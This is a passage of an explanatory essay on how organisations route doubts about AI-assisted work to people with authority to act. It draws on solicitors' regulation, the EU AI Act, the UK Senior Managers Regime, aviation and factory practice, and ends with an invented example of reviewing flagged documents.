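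Solicitors must promptly report to the SRA any facts that they reasonably believe could amount to a serious breach, including one of their own. The SRA's code of conduct lets them meet this duty by telling the compliance officer, on the understanding that the officer will make the report. It also forbids solicitors to retaliate against anyone who reports. The code doesn't set a number of days for "promptly", which leaves room for judgement.

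This route works better for errors that have already happened than for doubts. A junior who is unsure about a quotation in a draft has not seen a serious breach, and may never see one if somebody checks the quotation. The supervisor is still the obvious person to ask about such doubts. The compliance officer becomes more useful if the supervisor ignores the question, or if a false quotation has already gone to court.

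Compliance officers must record every breach and notify the regulator where appropriate, according to the SRA's review of the role, *Compliance officers*, but some may not be ready to do this. Only one of the legal compliance officers could describe the material requirements of their role to the reviewers. Junior lawyers may also be reluctant to approach them. Legal Futures' *COLPs failing to report problems to SRA, groundbreaking study finds*, which seems to date from the early years of the role, reports that a head of compliance doubted juniors would report small breaches to someone whom some regarded as "chief snitch". He expected them to speak to the firm's general counsel instead.

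A small firm can have a more basic problem when one person holds several roles. After finding four citations it could not verify, the Upper Tribunal gave the compliance officer of City Law Practice a week to name their author. The reply came from Zubair Rasheed, who was the compliance officer, the solicitor named on the claim form, and the author's supervisor and brother. Rasheed told the tribunal that a spreadsheet showed who had worked on each case, but the spreadsheet he produced did not include this one. Anyone at the firm who wanted to report his poor supervision to the compliance officer would have had to report it to him.

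The SRA is changing its rules so that nobody can both run a firm and oversee its compliance, because "weak internal challenge" can let problems go undetected, as New Law Journal's *SRA toughens up checks on firms* (2026) reports. The change applies to firms with a turnover above £600,000 or more than £2 million of client money. It will be phased in from January 2027, according to Kreston Reeves' *Law firm compliance changes*. An SRA director told the Law Gazette that firms will often not need to change anything if they already share decisions among several people.

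Legal Futures' *SRA “adding to confusion” around COLP/COFA changes* reports that a former head of legal at the SRA found the SRA's explanation of the rule change imprecise. Below the thresholds, a sole owner who manages the firm can remain its legal compliance officer. Where the roles do separate, an employee who takes over from the owner is more independent, and so a better person to tell about problems, but probably has less power to stop a filing or pay for more supervisors. The employee still has to take "all reasonable steps".

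### What 42 reports can show

The SRA's 42 reports from July 2025 to July 2026 concern potential misuse of AI, and the regulator may find no misconduct in some cases. Several investigations, including some into supervision, were still open in August, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026).

The number is small compared with the regulator's total workload. New Law Journal's *Misconduct reports soar at SRA* (2026) reports that the SRA reviewed almost 9,000 reports of potential misconduct in the six months to the end of April 2026. At that rate, AI would account for about one report in 400. Like Charlotin's database, though, these reports can leave out mistakes that a colleague corrects before filing.

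The SRA's warning notice mentions reports from senior judges and from solicitors who reported themselves. Both kinds of report will often come after a document has reached a court. The number of reports is therefore weak evidence of whether juniors raise doubts in time, or whether compliance officers hear about those doubts. Firms' records of breaches would be better evidence, if the firms keep them properly and the SRA collects them.

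Reporting oneself can bring a modest benefit. In a case that the Upper Tribunal decided alongside Rasheed's, an immigration adviser had cited a non-existent case and then reported himself to his regulators. The tribunal would otherwise have referred him, but it did not because he had already reported himself.

### What the EU AI Act requires of organisations

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, such as tools that prioritise emergency calls, assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A law firm's research tool would not normally count as high-risk, because the category covers AI legal research tools for judges but not for lawyers.

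Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

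A system's design can give an overseer the means to intervene, but having time to use them depends on the employer. Article 26 therefore places separate duties on the deployer, which must assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. These requirements are close to the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and others set out.

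Article 26 also requires the organisation to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed. It must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the national regulator for such products, without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

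Article 73 sets the deadlines for the provider's report to that authority. A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

| Type of incident | Latest time for the provider's report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
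| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |

These are maximum periods. The provider normally has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete first report and fill in the details later. OpenAI's Jason Kwon concluded that the company should have done this for the Medicare portal. Providers of some systems, such as AI in medical devices, have narrower duties under Article 73 because other laws already require incident reports.

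Suppose an ambulance service uses a high-risk AI tool to prioritise calls, and the tool wrongly gives a low priority to a patient who then dies. The call handler should have had the authority to override the tool, and the service must tell the provider immediately. The provider then has at most ten days to report to the authority. But these articles do not say whom the call handler should tell inside the service, or how fast. If the handler tells only a colleague who does nothing, the service may not consider itself aware of the incident, and it could be weeks before anyone starts counting the ten days.

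An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 73 is in a different chapter but also concerns high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until those duties apply.

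### Senior managers in banks and insurers

The Senior Managers Regime began in British banking in 2016 and expanded to insurers in 2018. It grew out of anger after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

Under the regime, each senior manager has a document that states their responsibilities, and the regulators must approve the manager before they start. A bank or insurer also keeps a map that shows how responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulators can act against the manager, but they have to show that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Senior managers may delegate work if they choose a suitable person and oversee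 the work effectively.

The document links responsibility to authority because it describes the part of the business that the executive runs. An executive responsible for a bank's lending can usually demand better testing of an AI system that scores loan applicants, or stop using it. The link is weaker when several executives share a system. The technology chief may control the model, while the head of lending controls how staff use it and the chief risk officer reviews it.

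The regime is less clear about whom a worker should tell if they notice that the model is turning down suitable applicants. The worker may not know which executive is responsible for the model, and the rules don't require the firm to show every employee the map. Larger banks and insurers must have a whistleblowing channel and appoint a non-executive director to champion it, but an employee with an ordinary doubt may find using it too drastic. The firm must notify its regulators immediately of sufficiently serious matters, but as with the AI Act, this duty helps only once the information reaches someone who recognises its importance.

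In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury for their "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, explaining, among other things, how much assurance senior managers need about AI systems and how the regime applies when those systems cause harm.

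The FCA says it does not need extra rules for AI because existing ones already apply, including its consumer protection rules and the Senior Managers Regime. This does not address the committee's complaint that executives cannot tell what the regime requires of them, which can be true even if the regime covers AI. An executive responsible for a conventional loan formula can ask someone to explain why it rejected a customer. With a more opaque model, it is harder to know whether a test report and a monthly sample of decisions would count as reasonable steps. Specific examples of reasonable steps would make this clearer without changing the law, though they could also encourage executives to do only the minimum the examples describe.

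### Which regime joins responsibility to authority

| | Solicitors | EU AI Act | Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The lawyer, the supervisor and the firm's managers | The provider for design, the deployer for use | A named executive for each area, alongside the firm |
| Authority and support | Supervisors need expertise, time and real control | Overseers need competence, training, authority and support | Executives run the area they answer for |
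| Whom a worker tells | The supervisor or the compliance officer | Articles 14, 26 and 73 name no internal contact | The firm's own channels, including whistleblowing |
| How fast | In good time before deadlines; serious breaches promptly | Serious incidents immediately, with limits of 2, 10 or 15 days for the provider | Sufficiently serious matters immediately |

The AI Act has the most explicit requirement for authority, but it gives that authority to the call handler, who must be able to override the tool, and the legal duty to the ambulance service, which answers to the regulator if it breaches Article 26. This protects the handler from being the only one held responsible. It also means that no individual at the service has to answer under the Act for whether handlers have time to override the tool.

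Under the Senior Managers Regime, the same person has both responsibility for the work and control over it, at least on paper. This is nearly true for solicitors when a supervisor has real control over the work, and the SRA's guidance discourages lawyers from agreeing to supervise without it. The arrangement is weakest for compliance officers, because an employee in that role may have to answer for decisions that a more powerful partner makes.

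### Does naming a person create a scapegoat?

Naming a responsible person can make it easier for an organisation to blame that person after a failure and leave its staffing, tools and deadlines unchanged. If the person had little control, naming them has set them up as a moral crumple zone. Holding a formal role can also make a personal failing more serious. According to Solicitor News, a tribunal suspended the solicitor Michelle Niaz for nine months in January 2026 over unauthorised practice and accounting failures. It assessed her culpability as high and noted that she held both of her firm's compliance roles. The failures were her own, so she was not a scapegoat, but the case may make capable people reluctant to take such roles.

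In *Ayinde*, the High Court found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings against Forey but decided not to, partly because a case against her alone could not address possible failings by the people who had trained her, supervised her and allocated her work. She claimed that nobody had checked her written work, but her chambers disputed this. The court asked the barristers' regulator to look into her supervision as well as her conduct.

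The argument for naming who is responsible is that a task nobody in particular owns doesn't get done, as happened with the citation check in the Lacey case. The banking commission made a similar complaint about collective decisions. Naming a contact also helps a worker who has noticed something wrong. Hussain knew whom to tell, but Services Australia's public inbox shows what can happen when a sender doesn't.

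The TSB case suggests that a regulator can hold a named person to account without excusing the organisation. In 2018, the bank's move to a new computer system locked many customers out of their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer who had run the area in question, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main supplier properly. But his fine came five years after the failure, which delayed any lesson others could take from it.

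The objection that naming a responsible person creates a scapegoat is strong when a rule names the last person to see the AI's output, who often can't change the deadline or the tool. It is much weaker when the rule names someone who can, and judges them on whether they took reasonable steps rather than on whether something went wrong. Even then, naming someone doesn't guarantee better checking, as the full-responsibility group in Liu and Wu's experiment suggests. The case for a named owner is stronger for decisions such as delaying a filing, suspending a tool or hiring another reviewer, because a worker with a doubt can rarely do any of these alone.

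## How organisations design an escalation path

Laws set deadlines for telling a regulator about a serious incident, but employers have to design most of the internal escalation path. That path needs a rule for when to report, someone to receive reports, someone authorised to stop the work, a time limit for each step and a backup if nobody answers. It also needs a record of what happened and a reply to the person who spoke up. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends a clear escalation path for each AI system involved in critical decisions, but doesn't list these parts.

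Software companies, car factories and airlines developed versions of most of these practices long before language models existed. The evidence for them is uneven, and some suit an AI tool better than others.

### What triggers a report

Many software companies keep engineers on call at all hours and sort faults by severity. If customers can't use the service, the company phones an engineer even at night, while a cosmetic fault waits until morning. Severity depends on the effect on customers, so an engineer can raise the alarm without knowing the cause.

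AI errors often need a different kind of trigger. A false citation, for example, has no visible effect until someone looks it up. A law firm could tell staff to report any quotation they can't find in the official text. That rule would have covered the first letter in Cork v Smith, because a search for the quoted words had failed before the letter went out. The junior lawyer would not have had to decide whether the tool was wrong.

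Without a trigger, people tend to work the way they already know. Faas and colleagues ran workshops on AI grading with twelve participants, all of whom had graded student work before, but not with AI. That may be why so many of them tried to check every answer. One blamed the layout of the answers for a return to old habits. Participants also had different ideas about what they were responsible for. One said that somebody had to be responsible for the grade, "and we can't say it is the AI".

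The groups later proposed checking only some answers, such as those with zero or full marks, or those of students just below the pass mark. When they designed their own screens on paper, two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer. One of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them. Several participants wanted to see the tool's confidence in its grades so they could start with the least certain ones.

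Sorting cases by the tool's confidence and looking for unusual cases would both save time, but nobody tested whether either catches more errors. Sorting works only if the tool's confidence is lower when it is wrong, and looking for unusual cases won't catch errors in ordinary ones.

### Who receives it

An on-call rota names one engineer for each hour of the week, and the alert goes to that person's phone. A shared inbox makes no one in particular responsible for reading it, and OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unnoticed in one.

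The person who understands the work often doesn't understand the AI tool. A partner can judge a legal argument but may not know why a tool keeps inventing paragraphs of the Insolvency Rules. A junior who must choose between the partner and the IT department has to diagnose the problem before reporting it. It is simpler to have one person take every report and bring in a specialist when needed.

Sometimes the person who receives the report is the one whose judgement is in doubt. In December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain had not responded properly to his crew's remarks about the fuel. The other two flight crew members had either not fully grasped the danger or not managed to convey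 their concern to him.

United Airlines began the training now called crew resource management in 1981, and other airlines followed. It teaches captains to invite challenges and junior pilots to make them. Junior pilots learn to state their concern, propose an action and repeat themselves if necessary. Under one version, the two-challenge rule, a pilot who gets no adequate response to two challenges takes over the controls.

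*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 studies of crew training. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators, but the studies did not establish whether it made flying safer. Crew members also often stay silent despite the training. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed more than 1,700 crew members at a European airline, who reported speaking up in only about half of the situations where they thought it necessary.

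This wording is easy to use in an office. A junior lawyer can say, "I can't find this rule, and I don't think we should send the letter until one of us has." But the junior has no controls to take over if the partner dismisses the concern. An office therefore needs to name a third person whom staff can go to when they have raised a doubt twice without getting a proper answer. Duke's sepsis nurses do not seem to have had such a person.

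### Who may stop the work

In Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a problem can pull a cord that runs along the assembly line. (Some plants have replaced the cord with a button.) A signal calls the team leader, and the line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point. The line then stops automatically unless the leader has dealt with the problem.

The cord is therefore mainly a way to call for help. In a Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Kentucky, Mishina (1992) reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that only about one of these pulls stopped the line. Workers could pull it for small doubts because doing so usually caused little disruption.

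It is harder to show that the cord itself improves quality. In 1984, Toyota and General Motors (GM) reopened a closed GM plant in Fremont, California, with many of its former workers and Toyota's methods, including the cord. The plant's quality soon ranked among the best at GM. But Toyota had also changed the training, the management and how the work was organised.

An office can copy the automatic stop. If nobody has resolved a flag on a document by the deadline, the document is not sent out. Many offices do the opposite and treat silence as approval. A stop can do more harm in an office than in a factory, however, since a late filing may lose a client's case. An emergency service that switches off a triage tool still has to answer the calls. According to Gaube and colleagues, many air traffic control organisations handle this problem by keeping a basic backup system that can do just enough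 to land every aircraft safely.

Staff also have to believe they are allowed to stop or override a tool. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, guidance that staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor published in September 2025, describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the power to override it but often couldn't in practice, because they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

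The guidance concludes that people can exercise this authority only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system. It is not a legal interpretation or a statement of the Supervisor's policy, so an employer breaks no rule by ignoring it. There is also a limit to what authority can achieve. In an experiment the guidance cites, 1,400 professionals followed an AI system designed to be fair no more readily than an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

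Toyota lets workers on the line stop production. Amazon reportedly planned to require senior approval for AI-assisted code, which would give that power to someone who may be the last to see a problem. A sensible compromise for AI tools is to let anyone put a single document or decision on hold, but to let only someone who can judge what would replace the tool suspend it entirely.

### Training people to use the path

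Staff can make little use of their authority if they don't know how the tool fails. The European Union guidance recommends teaching them how the system works, what it can't do, how to take back control and what they are meant to achieve. They should also know whether a missed problem or a false alarm does more harm. For example, a patient may die if a hospital overlooks a cancer, which is far more serious than the annoyance a bank causes by wrongly blocking a customer's payment.

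Training should also include examples of the system getting things wrong. The guidance cites research that found experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias. A law firm, for example, could give new staff a brief with a few invented cases and have them look up each one.

Employers rarely check whether their instructions to human overseers work. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the researcher Johann Laux describes an employer who hands an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks a box to confirm that the overseer has been properly instructed. He would prefer to test afterwards whether the overseer follows the instructions, though he admits this is slow and expensive. Laux also says people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is checking it. That extra trust is misplaced if the checking doesn't work.

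### How long each step may take, and who is next

If a report has no time limit, staff can put it off while they deal with work that does. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book about how Google runs its services, says on-call engineers typically have five minutes to respond to a fault in a service that customers use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. These limits apply to starting work on a fault, since nobody can promise how long a repair will take.

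Many of Google's teams also have a second engineer on call. In some teams, alerts that the first engineer misses automatically go to the second, so whoever raised the alert doesn't have to decide whether to bother another person. The book describes what one company found workable, but it does not compare teams with and without a backup.

Both practices suit AI-assisted work with a deadline. A law firm could give a supervisor 15 minutes to acknowledge a flag before it goes to another partner. The backup needs the same authority as the first contact, because someone who can only take a message would delay the decision further.

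The time needed for the check itself depends on the decision. In the European Union guidance's example, checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. An employer who sets a single time target for both will either allow too long for the first or rush the second. Productivity targets can also lead staff to rush checks. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, targets rewarded the number of debt notices, and many staff processed notices without a proper review.

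### What goes on record, and what the reporter hears

A useful record of a report contains the tool's output, the reason for the doubt, the names of those who received the report, their decision and the time of each step. Organisations should also keep records of reports that turned out to be mistaken. Without these records, several people can each notice the same fault without anyone seeing a pattern. Records can also protect the person who made the report, as they did the paralegal in *Ayinde*.

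Staff may leave out embarrassing details if they expect the record to be used against them. Google's engineers aim to write blameless reviews of serious incidents, looking for causes in the system and assuming that everyone acted reasonably on what they knew. Similarly, if a controller misses a critical alert, the European Union guidance suggests asking why so many alerts had piled up. This approach needs a limit in professional work, because a solicitor remains responsible for a false citation even if the firm's system made the mistake likely.

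Without a reply, someone who reports a fault learns nothing about the tool. A radiologist, for example, may never hear whether she was right about a missed bleed. Software can provide part of that reply. In the workshops by Faas and colleagues, most participants added progress bars to their designs. The researchers suggest also showing overseers what their work achieved, such as how many AI errors they found or how many students passed because of a correction. This might have helped participants who said the task made them feel useless. Some groups also wanted to discuss unusual answers with other overseers, which would spread news of a fault faster than a formal report.

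### An oversight template and its four trials

Organisations can record all this in the template by Gaube and colleagues. The first part describes the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them. The second part covers the purpose of the oversight, the technology that supports it, the people who do it and how they are organised. It includes fields for authority, responsibility, incident logs and escalation routes. The third part sets out how the overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene.

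An organisation can fill in the second and third parts separately for up to three kinds of overseer. Real-time overseers deal with individual cases as they arise. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases, and compliance overseers check that the system meets legal and contractual requirements.

Teams from among the paper's own authors tried the template on four uses of AI.

| Use | Who sees a problem first | Who can stop the tool | Where a report goes |
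|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring job interviews | Hiring manager | Technician or compliance officer | Technician and compliance officer |
| Air traffic control | Controller | Controller or supervisor | Supervisor and technical staff, some of them on call |
| Automated insulin delivery | Patient or carer | Patient or carer | Clinician, who reviews the data about every three months |
| Reading head scans | Radiologist | Senior radiologists and safety teams | Local system for reporting discrepancies |

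These were exercises on paper, not trials at a working hospital or airport, so they can show that filling in the form exposes a gap, but not that it prevents errors. The escalation route can depend heavily on what the AI is used for. In the insulin example, patients have full authority to switch the pump to manual control, because a patient whose pump gives too much insulin can't wait for a quarterly review.

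In the hiring example, an AI system scores each applicant from 0 to 100 based on a recorded interview. It makes more transcription errors when the sound is poor, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. The hiring manager checks individual applicants and can ignore a score. The technician watches for shifts in the scores of whole groups, and the compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is unfair.

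Gaube and colleagues found a risk of diffusion of responsibility between two overseers of this system. The completed form lists three roles, and the paper doesn't identify which two it means. They are probably the technician and the compliance officer, because either can stop the system at their own discretion. Suppose the scores of non-native speakers start to fall, and the hiring manager, who has no power to stop the system, sees the bad transcripts and tells both of them. The technician may leave the decision to the compliance officer because it concerns fairness, while the compliance officer waits for the technician to confirm a fault.

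One way to fix this would be to require the technician to suspend the system as soon as the gap between groups passes an agreed limit, and to let only the compliance officer approve its return. Neither could then expect the other to make their decision.

The template has no field for how quickly someone must answer a report, or for who should receive it next if they don't. Users may add their own fields, and an organisation with deadlines should add these two. Without them, a report could go unanswered for hours even if the completed form lists the right people.

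### An invented example: six flags and two hours

The figures in this example are invented. An office produces 60 AI-assisted documents a day, and 3 of them contain a serious error. Staff flag 6 documents a day for a second look. On average, 2.4 of these flags are correct and 3.6 are false alarms, which leaves 0.6 errors a day that nobody flags. The flags reach a single reviewer at 3pm, and the documents go out at 5pm. Each flag takes 40 minutes to check, so all 6 would take 240 minutes, but she has only 120.

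If she finds every error in the documents she checks and takes the flags in no particular order, she catches an average of 1.2 errors in the three flags she has time for. The other flagged documents go out at 5pm with another 1.2 errors. The 0.6 unflagged errors also go out, so the office misses 1.8 of the day's 3 errors.

| Arrangement | Flags checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
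| One reviewer, no change | 3 of 6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Second reviewer from 3pm to 5pm | 6 of 6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Flagging only the three strongest doubts | 3 of 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Earlier cut-off for half the documents | 6 of 6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

A second reviewer solves the problem if the two reviewers split the flags between them. If both check the same three documents, the office pays for two more hours of work and catches nothing extra.

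The earlier cut-off works because the reviewer can start sooner. If half the documents are ready at 1pm, she can check about three flags before the others arrive and three afterwards. This takes two extra hours of reviewing time, the same as hiring a colleague for two hours, and she has to be free from 1pm. The people who write the early documents also have two hours less to do so, and rushing could introduce new errors.

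The result of flagging less depends on which flags staff drop. The table's figures hold only if staff can tell strong doubts from weak ones well enough for 1.8 of the three remaining flags to be right. If they drop flags at random, only 1.2 will be right and the office will miss 1.8 errors, as many as before. The reviewer would still clear her list by 5pm, so a manager who looks only at the list would think the problem was solved. If staff can rank their doubts, it is better to keep all six flags and have her start with the strongest. She would catch the same 1.8 errors, and the office would know which three documents nobody had checked.

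The office could also copy Toyota and hold back any document she hasn't checked. It would miss only 0.6 errors without any extra staff, but three documents a day would be late, and on average 1.8 of those would have been fine. The delay may be acceptable for routine letters but not for court filings.

All these figures are for an average day. If each document has a one in ten chance of being flagged, independently of the others, more than six flags will arrive on about two days in five. An office with exactly enough time for six flags will therefore send out some flagged documents unchecked.

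### Too many reports and too few

An office can receive more reports than it can check, or so few that errors pass unchallenged. These problems need opposite remedies, so a manager has to know which one the office has before changing anything.

There are too many reports when the receiver can't get through them, or when the errors found by checking the weakest ones don't justify the time. The share of false alarms is a poor guide to this. In the example, 60% of the flags are false, but checking all six takes 240 minutes and finds 2.4 errors, or 100 minutes for each error. That is time well spent if an error could lose a case. If a flag had only a one in ten chance of being right, checking would take 400 minutes per error found, which might still be worthwhile.

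Google's limit for engineers on call rests on similar arithmetic. Its book estimates that an incident takes about six hours to deal with, including follow-up work, so an engineer should handle no more than two in a 12-hour shift. The book also warns that engineers who look after a very quiet system lose practice and confidence, so it recommends that everyone be on call at least once or twice a quarter.

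Too few reports are harder to detect than too many. According to the European Union guidance, an audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of a tool for assessing domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. That percentage alone can't show whether the tool was usually right or officers had stopped questioning it.

Organisations can check some of the cases that nobody flagged to see whether staff are missing more errors than they used to. In the invented office, 54 unflagged documents contain 0.6 errors, or one in 90. A reviewer who checks one of them a day would find an error about every 90 working days, which is too slow to show a change. The guidance adds that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, so it may reveal harm too late to prevent it.

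Planting errors would show sooner whether staff are still catching mistakes. Airports insert false images of weapons and other threats into the X-ray scans of bags and tell the screener at once whether they spotted them. The office could plant one document with a known error each day. If staff flag errors at the usual rate of 80%, they should catch about 16 of the 20 planted in a month, so a drop to 10 would be a clear warning. The office would have to tell staff that it does this and make sure that no planted error reaches a client.

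Feedback can help with both problems. Suppose the reviewer explains each false alarm, and staff learn that half of them come from an unusual but correct way of citing a source. Staff stop flagging these citations, and the flags fall from 6 to 4.2 a day. The reviewer still has time for only three, but she catches about 1.7 errors a day instead of 1.2 because more of the flags she checks point to real errors.

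The same message can also do harm, because staff who hear only that most of their flags were wrong may report fewer of everything, including real errors. The reviewer would then get a shorter list, as if staff had dropped flags at random. To avoid this, she also needs to tell people when they were right and treat a reasonable false alarm as part of the job, as Toyota's team leaders do with most pulls of the cord. A two-sentence reply should be enough, but the office has to allow time for it. At five minutes each, six replies take half an hour, a quarter of the time she has before the deadline, so she should write them after 5pm.
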